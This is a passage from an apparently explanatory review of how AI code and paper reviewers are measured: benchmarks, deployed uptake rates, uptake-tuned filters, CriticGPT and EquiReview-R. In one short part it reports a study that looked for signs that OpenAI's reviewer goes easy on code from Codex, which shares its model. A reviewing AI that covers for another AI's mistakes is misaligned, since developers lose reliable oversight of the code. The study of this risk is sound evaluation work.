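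None of the tested models is among the leaders at the end of 2026, and GPT-5.2 is about a year old. The four models in the table were given only the changed lines and a short description, and could not run the code or use other tools. A current model with such tools would probably find more than a third of the bugs. However, the bugs and their fixes have been public for years, so some models may have been trained on them, which would inflate their scores.

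#### Why a useful comment need not be an important one

Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, has a higher usefulness rate than GPT-5-mini but finds less than a quarter as many known bugs as GPT-5-mini does with self-revision. This can happen because the usefulness rate counts any valid suggestion, even one about style, the same as a bug found.

The usefulness rate can also hide important comments. Each item has only one known bug, so a comment that exposes a different, equally serious bug is classed as a valid suggestion, just like a remark about a variable name. We therefore can't tell how many of Gemini Code Assist's useful comments were trivial, and its 8.1% may understate what it contributes.

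The usefulness rate depends on the judge's instructions as well as on which model is the judge. When three judges graded the same one-pass comments from GPT-5.2 under three sets of instructions, the usefulness rate ranged from 15% to 99%, while the detection rate ranged only from 22% to 31%. The lowest usefulness rate came from instructions meant to be lenient.

#### Why the two versions disagree about self-revision

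The March version of CR-Bench seemed to show that a reviewer could find more bugs only by making more noise. In November, self-revision improved both rates for every model. The figures below come from the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and give known bugs found, then comments classed as useful:

| Reviewer | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 27.0% / 83.6% | 26.4% / 81.7% |
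| GPT-5.2, self-revision | 32.8% / 66.1% | 32.2% / 89.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 18.4% / 74.3% | 21.3% / 74.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, self-revision | 27.6% / 47.7% | 28.2% / 78.5% |

Between the two versions, Pereira and colleagues softened the judge's instructions, telling it to class a comment as noise only if it is really annoying or unhelpful. That change is a poor explanation for the higher self-revision scores, because a more forgiving judge should have raised the one-pass scores too, and those barely moved. Self-revision also comes out ahead under the strict instructions, which class unsupported speculation as noise. Under them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 50.7% of GPT-5.2's self-revised comments useful, compared with 38.2% of its one-pass comments.

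More likely, the self-revised reviews themselves differed. If recall and precision count the same hits, the March figures imply that GPT-5.2 wrote about 1,100 comments with self-revision, compared with about 1,600 in November. The instructions for revising had also changed. In the March paper, a key sentence breaks off after "Look for bugs you". The November text completes it, lists kinds of failure to look for and forbids repeating earlier comments. If the model received the broken version, the prompt pushed it to find more bugs but gave little guidance on where to look. Pereira and colleagues may have changed other settings too, but the comparison suggests that asking a critic to look again doesn't have to add noise.

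The evidence that self-revision helps is also weaker for the strongest model, GPT-5.2. Its gain in detection was 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the judge, and could be due to chance. The three weaker models had larger gains relative to where they started, and most of those gains were statistically significant.

### Critical and minor flaws in papers

Papers have no equivalent of a bug fix that shows where the mistake was, so for PRISM, Phan and colleagues built a list of flaws from the reviews themselves. They took 600 papers from three machine-learning conferences and had a model extract every flaw that human or AI reviewers had raised. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, checked each flaw against the paper, discarded the invalid ones and graded the rest as critical (such as a faulty proof) or minor (such as a typo).

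PRISM reports the share of critical flaws and the share of minor flaws that each reviewer found. Its severity weights affect only the order score described earlier.

| Reviewer | Critical flaws found | Minor flaws found | Order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 31.1% | 25.3% | 0.975 |
| Reviewer2 | 64.4% | 47.0% | 0.972 |
| DeepReview | 34.9% | 23.1% | 0.967 |
| TreeReview | 24.5% | 31.6% | 0.977 |
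| CycleReviewer | 22.3% | 17.9% | 0.969 |
| SEA | 19.7% | 20.8% | 0.984 |

TreeReview found more of the minor flaws than the human reviewers did but fewer of the critical ones, a difference that a single total would hide. It spent about 26% of its effort on presentation.

The order score is much less informative because it barely penalizes a poor order. Phan and colleagues conclude that all the reviewers normally put critical flaws first, but the score could hardly have shown otherwise. SEA has the best order score even though it found the fewest critical flaws.

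Reviewer2's lead is also hard to interpret. The list of flaws comes from the reviews, so a reviewer that raises many valid points adds more flaws to the list. A flaw that only Reviewer2 noticed counts as one that it found and the others missed. The list also omits any flaw that no reviewer noticed, which makes every reviewer's share of flaws found too high. Reviewer2 may be better at finding critical flaws, but some of its advantage probably comes from saying more.

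The division into critical and minor is uncertain too. When 15 senior researchers regraded flaws from 25 of the papers, their agreement with the model judge on severity was only 0.33 by Cohen's kappa. Phan and colleagues point out that the researchers and the judge never differed by more than one grade, but a larger difference is impossible on a two-grade scale.

They also found no invented critical flaws in any review, human or AI, only invented minor ones. This seems at odds with the unfounded major allegations that Zhang and colleagues set out to remove from reviews. A judge that has just labeled a flaw as invented may then rate it minor, however serious the accusation was.

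Human reviewers found a larger share of the critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, while none of the AI systems showed a significant difference. Phan and colleagues regard such results as the strongest evidence that AI reviewers lack expert judgment. But the conferences used the human reviews to decide which papers to reject, so some connection between the flaws those reviewers found and rejection was inevitable.

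### Flawed answers alongside sound ones

Every item in CR-Bench contains a bug, but a fair test also needs items without bugs. Adding comments, even trivial ones, also can't lower a reviewer's detection rate.

*FindTheFlaws*, a group of five datasets, does include sound work. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected long answers to difficult questions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and other subjects. Some of the answers are correct, and others contain errors that experts have located or described. The errors have various origins:

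- In medicine, they are real mistakes by GPT-4, mostly on questions that the researchers chose because the model had got them wrong. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question.
- In science, GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions, and experts rewrote most of them to fool a non-expert who could search the internet.
- In programming, GPT-4 inserted a subtle bug into a working program, and the researchers kept the program only if it then failed a test.

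In science and programming, the flaw matters almost by definition because it makes the final answer wrong or the program fail, so no judge has to rate its severity. This is the simplest form of the consequence test, but it works only for questions with a definite answer. It can't be used on a paper with an overstated conclusion, for example, because there is no final answer to check.

In the conference version of the study, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models could tell if a solution was sound and whether they could name the error in a flawed one. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the error. The best model named the expert's error in 69% of the flawed science solutions. In medicine the figure was 80%, compared with 34% for a single clinician, although several clinicians working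 together might have done better.

The hardest items were arguments that gave the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. For example, the program might be broken, but not at the line identified in the argument. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of these arguments, and human programmers did so in 26%. A test that checks only the verdict would count such an argument as a success, even though a programmer who followed it would leave the real bug in place.

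Experts can dispute even a supposedly known answer. For 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither of the two clinicians who answered chose the official answer, and Recchia and colleagues set those questions aside. The models they tested are much weaker than the current best models, so the scores are better evidence of which tasks are difficult than of what AI critics can do now.

Including sound solutions penalizes a critic for condemning good work, but not for surrounding a real flaw with trivia, since the scores don't reflect how many other complaints it made. Benchmark developers could measure both with matched pairs like those of Zhang and colleagues, testing the critic on each flawed item and on a repaired copy. CR-Bench already has the fix for each bug, though the fix may need adapting to the older code. A critic would earn credit for a warning only if it gave that warning on the flawed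 copy and not on the repaired one. Further comments on the repaired code wouldn't necessarily be false alarms, since it might contain other bugs, but their number would show how much a developer still has to read after the known problem is fixed.

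## Records of deployed AI reviewers

Tests on work with known flaws measure what an AI reviewer can find, but not what people do with its comments. Companies that run AI reviewers usually report an uptake rate, the share of comments after which the author changes the work. Published rates range from under 1% to over 70%, partly because the definitions differ. A high rate shows that authors found the comments worth acting on, but the comments may not have mattered. Authors act more often when the fix is easy, though they don't consistently act on trivial comments more than on serious ones.

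### How often authors act on the comments

Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's reviewer, often with help from the coding agent Codex. The rate was 53% for pull requests written by people and 46% for those written entirely by Codex.

Codex and the reviewer share the same underlying model, so Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs that the reviewer goes easy on Codex's code. They take the similar uptake rates as evidence that it is about as effective on Codex's code as on human-written code, though they acknowledge that the two kinds of pull request differ. The comparison can't rule out the most worrying problem, that the model overlooks the same mistakes when reviewing code as when writing it, because mistakes that draw no comment don't affect the uptake rate. In a separate test on issues that people had already identified,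 the reviewer found a larger share of those in human-written code than of those in Codex's code.

OpenAI also had people grade comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, and these grades are better evidence of importance than uptake is. The general model GPT-5, given only the changed lines and a default prompt, made many high-impact comments but also many false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained for code review, was less likely to make incorrect or unimportant comments.

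Other companies also publish uptake rates. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that posted over 54,000 comments in a year at the software company Atlassian. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one with more than 12,000 weekly users at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Google's figure comes from *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), and Uber's comes from ZenML's summary, *AI-Powered Code Review Platform at Scale* (2025).

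Two studies cover open-source projects on GitHub. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) compares several review tools with human reviewers. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analyses 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex.

| Reviewer | What counted as uptake | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The author changed the code in response | 52.7% | not given |
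| Atlassian | The author changed the commented lines in the next commit | 38.7% | 44.5% |
| ByteDance (Go language) | Someone later changed a flagged line | 26.7% | 35–46% |
| Google | Later changes appeared to resolve the comment | about 40% | not given |
| Uber | The author addressed the comment | 65% | 51% |
| GitHub tools, 2025 study | The comment led to a code change | 0.9–19.2% | 60% |
| Copilot on GitHub | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 72.9% | not given |
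| Cursor on GitHub | Same | 67.2% | not given |
| Codex on GitHub | Same | 54.8% | not given |

These rates can't be used to rank the reviewers. Marking a discussion as resolved takes one click and requires no change to the code. Atlassian's figures cover a single week in July 2025, and ByteDance's 26.7% was the highest rate in 18 weeks. The comparison with human reviewers is also uneven, because people ask questions and discuss designs, while companies often filter out AI comments that are unlikely to lead to a change.

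### What reactions and surveys add

Many review tools let developers click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each comment. Trębacz and colleagues report that over 80% of reactions to OpenAI's reviewer were positive. *A Note on Code Quality Score* reports about 60% for a Meta reviewer that looks for maintainability problems.

These percentages leave out everyone who didn't click. *HalluJudge* (2026), a study of invented claims in AI reviews, includes a sample of 2,000 comments by Atlassian's reviewer. Developers reacted to 557 of them and gave 370 a thumbs-up, which is 66% of the reactions but 19% of the comments. At Google, about 10% of the automated review comments received explicit feedback. We don't know whether the developers who gave no feedback found the comments acceptable, trivial or not worth reading.

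Developers' reactions also don't measure omissions, because a developer who clicks thumbs-up on a sensible comment can't tell from it which issues the reviewer missed. Meta's developers filtered their reviewer's findings with a second model and hand-written rules. On a test set, this raised precision from 13.5% to 78.2% but cut recall from 9.25% to 1.2%. The set had about 80 code changes with two to four agreed issues each, so the filtered reviewer found about two to four issues in total. This result may understate the reviewer's ability, because the issues came from other models' reviews and a match required the same category label.

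Surveys can show what developers found wrong with the comments. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of nine developers who used a review tool for 15 days. Four said it saved them time. When asked what unsatisfactory reviews lacked, four said that the tool sometimes just explained the code, three that it focused on irrelevant areas, and two that it made factual errors. A test of correctness could miss the first two problems, which seven of the nine developers named. The group was small, and the models, from the Llama 2 generation, are long out of date.

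In ByteDance's larger survey of 137 users, 12.4% complained about correct but unnecessary comments and 10.9% complained about incorrect ones. Making the reviewer more accurate would therefore have addressed less than half of these complaints. Uptake stayed at around 15% for the first ten weeks even as precision improved, which also suggests that accuracy was not the only problem.

### Whether noisy reviews lead authors to give up

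Useless comments waste time, and they could also lead people to abandon good changes. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in GitHub pull requests, most of them written by AI agents. Pull requests with comments only from automated reviewers were merged 45.2% of the time, compared with 68.4% for those with comments only from people.

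To explain the difference, Chowdhury and colleagues measured the "signal" in the automated reviews using two lists of keywords. The first covered critical matters such as crashes, security holes and changes that break other programs, and the second covered important ones such as architecture, performance and maintainability. A pull request's signal ratio is the share of its comments that fall under either list. Of 98 pull requests closed without merging, 59 (60.2%) had a ratio of 30% or less. The researchers conclude that noise contributes substantially to abandonment.

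That conclusion doesn't follow, because they scored only the abandoned pull requests. Automated reviewers were also the only commenters on 127 merged pull requests. If 60% of those had equally noisy reviews, noise would be unrelated to the outcome. The lower merge rate doesn't settle the matter either, because people may not bother to comment on a change nobody wants. Lack of interest would then explain both the missing human comments and the abandonment.

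The signal ratio is also a rough measure of importance. The researchers checked by hand the comments that matched a keyword, but a comment such as "this charges the customer twice" might match nothing on either list and count as noise. Many of the pull requests had only a few comments, and one with a single comment can score only 0% or 100%. On 36 of the 98 pull requests, the automated reviewer was GitHub's security scanner rather than an AI critic that writes general reviews. The study suggests that many automated comments are about minor things, but it doesn't show whether they drive authors away.

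### Whether authors prefer trivial comments

Uptake may favour trivia, since authors might fix typos readily and put off anything difficult. None of these studies reports uptake by severity, but several report it by category. Sun and colleagues publish the most detailed figures, some of which appear below. A "magic number" is an unexplained number in the code, and SQL injection is an attack that slips database commands into user input.

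| Category of comment at ByteDance | Share of comments | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in converting or comparing data | 1.3% | 41.4% |
| Spelling errors | 8.0% | 31.5% |
| Use of a value that may be missing | 22.8% | 27.6% |
| Missing or poor code comments | 8.3% | 26.3% |
| Errors in algorithms or business logic | 3.5% | 18.9% |
| Magic numbers | 20.6% | 18.9% |
| SQL injection | 0.08% | 11.5% |
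| Naming conventions for variables | 0.6% | 5.9% |

Trivial categories rank near both the top and the bottom for uptake. Authors acted on comments about spelling far more often than comments about logic errors, but almost never on comments about naming conventions. When each category is weighted by its number of comments, uptake is roughly 27% for code defects and 21% for maintainability, so authors at ByteDance slightly favoured the more serious group. The SQL injection figure is too uncertain to mean much, since the published percentages suggest it represents about 3 comments out of 26.

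On GitHub the difference is reversed. Cynthia and colleagues publish counts which imply that developers accepted 67% of comments about functional problems and 74% of those about matters such as naming, documentation and structure. Much of this gap seems to come from how easy the fix was to apply. Developers accepted 75.5% of comments that included replacement code they could apply with one click, compared with 64.6% of the rest. Among comments with such code, those about functional problems did about as well as the others (74% and 76%). But only about two-fifths of the comments about functional problems included it, compared with two-thirds of the others.

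Comments with no explanation had the highest acceptance rate, at 84%. There were only 653 of them, and most concerned documentation, layout or naming, where the author can see the point immediately.

The reviewers' different specialities may also help explain their different uptake rates. Functional defects made up 88% or more of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex, but only 18% of those from Copilot, which had the highest uptake. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* reports that the company's developers acted on 36% to 43% of comments about readability, bugs and maintainability, but on a smaller share of those about design, which often call for broader changes.

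### Where uptake and importance come apart

A comment can matter even if the author doesn't change the code. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions marked unresolved in which a developer had replied to the AI reviewer. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment but not marked it resolved. In another 25 the developer postponed the work, and in 36 the problem needed further discussion. Developers rejected the comment as incorrect in 67 cases and defended the code as a deliberate design choice in 112. They dismissed only 11 comments as low-value. But developers probably don't reply to most trivial comments, and fewer than 7% of the unresolved comments had any reply.

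Conversely, an author can change the code without fixing the flaw. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts −3. The author first reformats the line, which makes the reviewer's comment look outdated even though the function still accepts −3. A later edit rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. The next edit fixes the problem completely, but a change in a different part of the program then brings it back.

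Alenezi built artificial code histories for 441 review concerns and tested the rule that a comment is resolved once its lines have changed. The rule marked the concern as resolved in 72.9% of the program versions that still contained the flaw. The histories were designed to include partial repairs and relapses, so the error rate in real projects may be much lower. The result still shows that an uptake rate based on changed lines does not measure how often flaws are repaired.

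Uptake is even less informative when a coding agent handles the comments, because an agent that applies every suggestion produces 100% uptake regardless of their value. In the GitHub study, AI agents alone had resolved only about 3% of the comments, and the researchers excluded these from their analysis of usefulness. That share is likely to grow as agents take over more of the work. Bond and Ketkar (2026) argue in *Building uReview*, a talk about Uber's reviewer, that accuracy matters more when agents read the reviews, and they combine uptake with the tone of developers' replies and records of what the agents did.

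A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described colleagues who introduce problems by following AI comments that sound sensible but are wrong. Such comments would count as successes if reviewers were measured by uptake rate. Even correct suggestions can have drawbacks. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 300 open-source projects, reports that the AI suggestions developers adopted added more complexity to the code than the human ones did.

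Finally, flaws that the reviewer doesn't mention don't affect the uptake rate. In the example with three critics, the author might well accept all ten of B's nitpicks, giving B an uptake of 100%. A, who found the serious bug but also raised a false alarm, would get 50%.

### How a reviewer tuned for uptake could drift

These gaps matter more once a company uses uptake to decide what its reviewer posts. Atlassian trained a filter on about 53,000 of its reviewer's past comments, each labelled by whether the author then changed the line. The filter estimates how likely a new comment is to lead to a change, and the reviewer posts only comments that score above a threshold. Atlassian chose the threshold by trying different settings on different users (A/B testing).

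The filter reads the text of the comment but not the code, so it can't check whether an alleged flaw exists. It learns which kinds of comments developers tend to act on. This is useful for removing vague remarks, but it could also remove important ones. Suppose a reviewer makes 50 comments about typos, of which developers act on 60%, and 50 about design flaws, of which they act on 20%. The overall uptake is 40%. A filter that drops every type of comment with an uptake below 40% would raise the rate to 60% by removing all the comments about design, and ten design flaws that developers would have fixed would stay in the code.

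Atlassian's reviewer doesn't seem to have drifted toward trivial comments. Bugs made up 2.8 times as large a share of its comments as of human reviewers' comments, and the humans wrote more about readability. But the company advises focusing on the types of comments that developers resolve, and leaves higher-level improvements to people. This division of work succeeds only if human reviewers look for design flaws. They wrote 36% fewer comments on pull requests where the AI reviewer had commented, which could mean that it saved them work or that they looked less carefully.

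ByteDance goes further and removes whole rules. Engineers at Google call a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no action on it, even if the warning is correct. Sun and colleagues apply a similar idea in considering whether to remove rules that are usually right but seldom lead to a change. In one example, a comment objected to the magic number 100, in line with the official style guide, and the developer gave it a thumbs-down. Uptake rose to 26.7% after they began removing weak rules, but part of that rise is automatic, because dropping the rules with the lowest uptake raises the average even if the remaining comments don't improve.

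Treating ignored comments as false alarms makes sense for nitpicks but is dangerous for rare, serious flaws. Judged by uptake alone, comments about SQL injection should be removed before comments about magic numbers. The order reverses under the invented figures used earlier for OpenAI's expected-value formula. If 3 of 26 SQL injection warnings each save 300 minutes and the other 23 are false alarms, the warnings still save 540 minutes overall. If 19 of 100 comments about magic numbers each save 2 minutes, the comments lose more than 460 minutes overall because of the time spent checking them, even if all 100 are correct.

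#### Better measures than overall uptake

The simplest correction is to report uptake separately for each severity level, with someone other than the reviewer assigning the levels. A company could then require high uptake for minor comments, which are worth reading only if they are nearly always welcome, and accept low uptake for critical warnings.

Companies could also track code after it is merged. When a bug is found, developers can trace it to the change that introduced it, as Pereira and colleagues did for CR-Bench, and check whether the reviewer flagged it. A comment that flagged the bug was valuable even if the author ignored it, and a bug that the reviewer didn't flag counts as an omission. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged pull requests at OpenAI now need follow-up bug fixes, but they give no figures, and other improvements at the company could have contributed.

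A company could measure what difference the comments make by withholding some of them at random. The reviewer would examine every pull request as usual, but authors would not see its comments on, say, one in ten. Suppose authors fix the flaw in 40% of cases when they see the comment and in 15% when they don't. The comments then raise the fix rate by 25 percentage points. The company could also compare how many bugs turn up later in the two groups. It would have to exempt warnings about severe security holes, so the method suits moderate and minor comments best.

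Without random assignment, even simple effects are hard to establish. At Atlassian, the median pull request took 14.4 hours to complete with AI comments and 20.7 hours without them. The two groups may have differed in other ways, though the typical time also fell after the company introduced the reviewer widely. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), an older industry study, found that the average time to close a pull request rose from under six hours to over eight after an AI reviewer was introduced. Since Atlassian already uses A/B tests to set its threshold, it could probably also withhold AI comments from a random set of pull requests without much extra work.

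### Letting users set the threshold

Teams differ in which problems they want reported, so several products let them decide. Users of OpenAI's reviewer can put instructions for all or part of a project in an AGENTS.md file. Trębacz and colleagues tested instructions ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. With stricter instructions, the reviewer raised fewer false alarms but missed more bugs. In *Level Up!*, 55% of developers reported using instructions written for their project or team to make AI reviews more precise.

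Claude's code reviewer reads a similar file called REVIEW.md. The independent developer Joe Fabisevich, writing as mergesort (2026), in *Calming Down Claude's Code Reviews*, describes in October 2026 how his team used one to stop long reviews of small changes. Its main instructions are:

- Report concrete bugs, and for each one name a situation that triggers it and what would then go wrong.
- Raise design or maintainability problems only if they have a clear consequence worth addressing now.
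- Skip style preferences, speculation and general requests for more tests or documentation.
- List findings by impact, normally in no more than 60 words each, but never drop a real issue to keep the review short.
- If there is nothing to report, say so in one line.

The file also allows up to two suggestions for later, marked as not blocking the merge. In effect, Fabisevich wrote a version of the consequence test in plain language and kept nitpicks few and separate. He is much happier with the results. In his example of a new review, the reviewer reports no actionable findings and notes that one test could be removed.

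This is one satisfied user's account, and it includes no measurements. The "before" review is a parody, so readers can't compare the two versions. Fabisevich also can't tell from a short review whether the instructions removed only the padding or also made Claude miss bugs. A team could test this by running the reviewer with and without the file on old changes that later turned out to contain bugs, and counting the bugs it catches each time.

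## Experiments that change what critics raise

Fabisevich changed what Claude's reviewer raised by rewriting its instructions, but he didn't measure the effect. Other researchers have measured such changes and shown that a critic can drop many unfounded criticisms while still catching as many serious flaws. Their experiments provide less evidence about nitpicks, because most either count nitpicks together with false alarms or don't count them.

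### Training a critic on human ratings

CriticGPT is the founding experiment. It belongs to the GPT-4 generation of mid-2024, so its results are now history, but its method still shows how human judgments of importance can get into a critic. McAleese and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote, inserts a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractor also checks that an existing critic model misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
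2. The contractor then compares four critiques of the altered code. Three come from models, and the fourth is the contractor's own description of the bug.
3. The contractor rates each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions. Does it include the known bug? Does it miss any clear and severe problem? Does it contain at least one nitpick, or at least one "fake problem" (a false alarm)? How concise is it, and how good is it overall compared with the others?
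4. A second model, called a reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict the overall ranking.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic so that it writes critiques the reward model scores highly.

The critic learns only from the overall ranking. The contractors were told to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks, but were given no formula for combining these qualities. Each contractor therefore decided how to weigh nitpicks against a serious bug, and the reward model learned something like the average of those decisions. This is more flexible than a fixed severity weight, but nobody can look up the trade-off that the critic ended up with.

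Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug to look for. Without one, a contractor has to check every claim and also notice any problems that all the critiques missed. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on ratings of unaltered code, those critics were far worse at finding bugs in an automated evaluation. The researchers suspect that disagreement among the contractors produced a poor reward model. Unaltered code also contains fewer severe bugs, so the critics had less to learn from.

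Training on artificially inserted bugs also led CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT until the researchers added a search step.

#### Choosing how much to say

The search step, Force Sampling Beam Search, writes many critiques of the same code and picks one. It forces the critic to quote another passage of the code and comment on it. The critic does this four different ways, and the system keeps the two versions with the highest reward scores and extends each of them in four ways again. After four rounds there are 28 critiques, 4 from the first round and 8 from each of the others. The system picks the one with the highest value of

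*reward score + bonus × number of highlighted passages*

Suppose a critique with two highlighted passages has a reward score of 1.0, and a second with five has a score of 0.7. With a bonus of 0.05 per passage, the first scores higher, 1.10 to 0.95. With a bonus of 0.2, the second scores higher, 1.7 to 1.4. They tie at 0.1.

McAleese and colleagues tried four bonus sizes, which produced critiques averaging two to five highlighted passages. With larger bonuses, critiques covered more of the serious problems but also contained more nitpicks and fake problems. A developer can therefore adjust this balance by changing the bonus, without retraining the critic.

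The bonus is the same for a passage with a security hole as for one with a badly chosen name, so only the reward score can distinguish them. OpenAI's expected-value formula instead subtracts a penalty for every comment. The bonus and the penalty conflict less than they seem to, because the contractors' ratings already favoured concise critiques and the bonus partly offsets that preference, though it does so equally for important and trivial comments.

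#### What the contractors' ratings showed

On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time, whether the alternative came from a human or from ChatGPT. The human critics were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Both models caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human critics did. The researchers think this is mainly because the human critics made fewer comments, and secondarily because they were unfamiliar with particular software libraries.

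Critiques that say more usually contain more nitpicks and fake problems, and the models' critiques contained them much more often than the human ones, although CriticGPT's did so less often than ChatGPT's. The researchers also formed teams in which a contractor edited CriticGPT's critique. The teams' rates of nitpicks and fake problems fell between those of humans and CriticGPT. On inserted bugs, their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's alone. The contractors mainly acted as a filter, often deleting the model's comments and less often adding their own.

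The paper charts these rates without exact figures and never shows nitpicks alone. One set of bars gives the share of critiques with a fake problem, and the other gives the share with a nitpick or a fake problem. If these were 35% and 60%, then 25% of critiques would contain a nitpick but no fake problem, and the total share with a nitpick could be anywhere from 25% to 60%. The comparison of different bonuses merges the two faults into a single score, which a critic could improve by inventing fewer bugs without reducing its nitpicks. A developer needs to know which fault changed, because a fake problem can lead someone to reject sound code, whereas a nitpick mostly wastes time. Counting critiques with "at least one" nitpick also treats one nitpick the same as six.

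Another of the researchers' tests comes closer to measuring importance. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, they asked a person to re-examine the answer using the critique. In 24% of cases, the reviewer found that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. These critiques changed the rating, which nitpicks rarely do. But the comparison favours the critic, because the 24% appears to cover only answers in which it had reported a problem. A persuasive but mistaken critique could also lower a rating.

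In a stricter experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to say which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem passed all the problem's tests. Critiques from an early version of the critic, without the search step, did not significantly help them.

### Checking old criticisms before adding new ones

While CriticGPT's training changed how the critic writes a critique, Zhang and colleagues' EquiReview-R corrects finished reviews of papers. They started from an AI reviewer called E3, which raises many concerns but checks few of them. In an analysis of earlier papers, about 96% of its concerns had no verdict on whether the evidence supported them. A previous revision system changed none of these initial concerns in 320 papers because it only revisited concerns that already had a provisional verdict.

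EquiReview-R deals with the existing concerns first. For each one, it records the alleged flaw, where it occurs in the paper, the strongest evidence on each side, and what would settle it. It then keeps the concern, narrows it, removes it, merges it with another or marks it as unresolved. For instance, if a review alleges that test data influenced the choice of model, the system looks for the authors' explanation of that choice and checks whether they consulted the test results. It may then keep the allegation, drop it or reduce it to a complaint about unclear reporting.

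It looks for omissions only after that, using two separate searches. The first uses the paper without the review, so that the review's focus can't narrow the search. The second uses the corrected review to find aspects of the paper that the review doesn't cover.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 271 new papers on AI. They also gave E3 about as much computation as EquiReview-R used, but let it spend the extra on generating more criticism:

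| | E3 | E3 with equal computation | EquiReview-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a major overcritique | 15.5% | 17.3% | 8.1% |
| Papers with a major omission | 14.4% | 13.7% | 12.5% |
| Concerns per review | 17.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 |

The number of papers with a major overcritique fell from 42 to 22, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The number with omissions fell from 39 to 34, but the test was designed to show only that omissions did not become much more common. The control with equal computation rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any system would do better with three times as much. Without the revision step, EquiReview-R's overcritique rate was 14.2%, nearly as high as E3's. Removing either search raised its omission rate to about 17%.

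On the matched pairs described earlier, EquiReview-R found 95.8% of the inserted issues and raised false concerns about 3.3% of the clean items. The control, E3 with equal computation, found 96.7% but raised false concerns about 10.8%. If the test had 120 pairs, which would fit these percentages, EquiReview-R missed one more issue than the control and raised nine fewer false alarms.

EquiReview-R is usually right when it marks a review as finished. It did so for 142 of the 271 papers, and the later search found a major omission in 8 of those (5.6%). It flagged the others for another round of work or for a person's judgment.

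All the judges in the main test were models from one family, so the same bias could affect many of the verdicts. As noted earlier, the judges also often disagreed about which concerns were major. Domain experts have not yet confirmed the result.

A lower rate of overcritique also doesn't mean fewer nitpicks, because nitpicks are correct. If a review correctly points out that a chart's label is unclear, the evidence supports the concern and there is no reason to remove it during revision. EquiReview-R's reviews contain about five fewer concerns than E3's, but some of the missing concerns were duplicates or false, and the results don't show how many of the remaining 13 are minor. An editor who wanted fewer nitpicks would still have to filter the concerns by importance.

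### Learning from experienced reviewers

Most critics for code learned from public reviews by people of very different ability. In *Improving Automated Code Reviews*, Lin, Treude and Thongtanunam (2024) tried to improve a small model called CodeReviewer without new data, by repeating experienced reviewers' comments several times in its training set. Reviewers counted as experienced if they had made at least 5% of a project's code changes or taken part in at least 5% of its reviews. Of 100 comments by the original model, 22 were suggestions that applied to the code, compared with 32 to 34 for the retrained versions. The retrained versions also commented on some logic errors and missing checks that the original had missed. But the two raters often disagreed about how to categorize comments, so the change in topics is uncertain.

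In the longer study that followed, Lin and colleagues weighted each comment by the reviewer's share of earlier work on the code. A comment by someone who had made half of the earlier changes counted about 1.65 times as much as one by a newcomer. They first checked that experience made a difference by comparing 88 comments from very experienced reviewers with 88 from reviewers with no record on the project. The experienced reviewers wrote more about defects and missing checks, while the newcomers wrote more about naming and layout. This supports the common belief about inexperienced reviewers more directly than the developer survey mentioned earlier, though the samples were small.

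They then trained 12 versions of the model, which measured experience in different ways, and sorted 100 comments from each:

| | Original model | 12 retrained versions | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that applied to the code | 42 | 37–54 | not rated |
| Comments about functional defects | 7 | 8–16 | 35 |
| Comments about visual matters such as spacing | 6 | 3–5 | 5 |
| Comments about naming | 7 | 5–9 | 12 |

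The headline result, a rise from 7 to 16 comments about functional defects (129%), comes from the best of the 12 versions, the only one whose increase was statistically significant. The 12 versions averaged 11 such comments. All 12 did better than the original model, which suggests a real effect, but they were all compared with the same 7 comments. If the original model happened to produce unusually few in that sample, every version would look better as a result.

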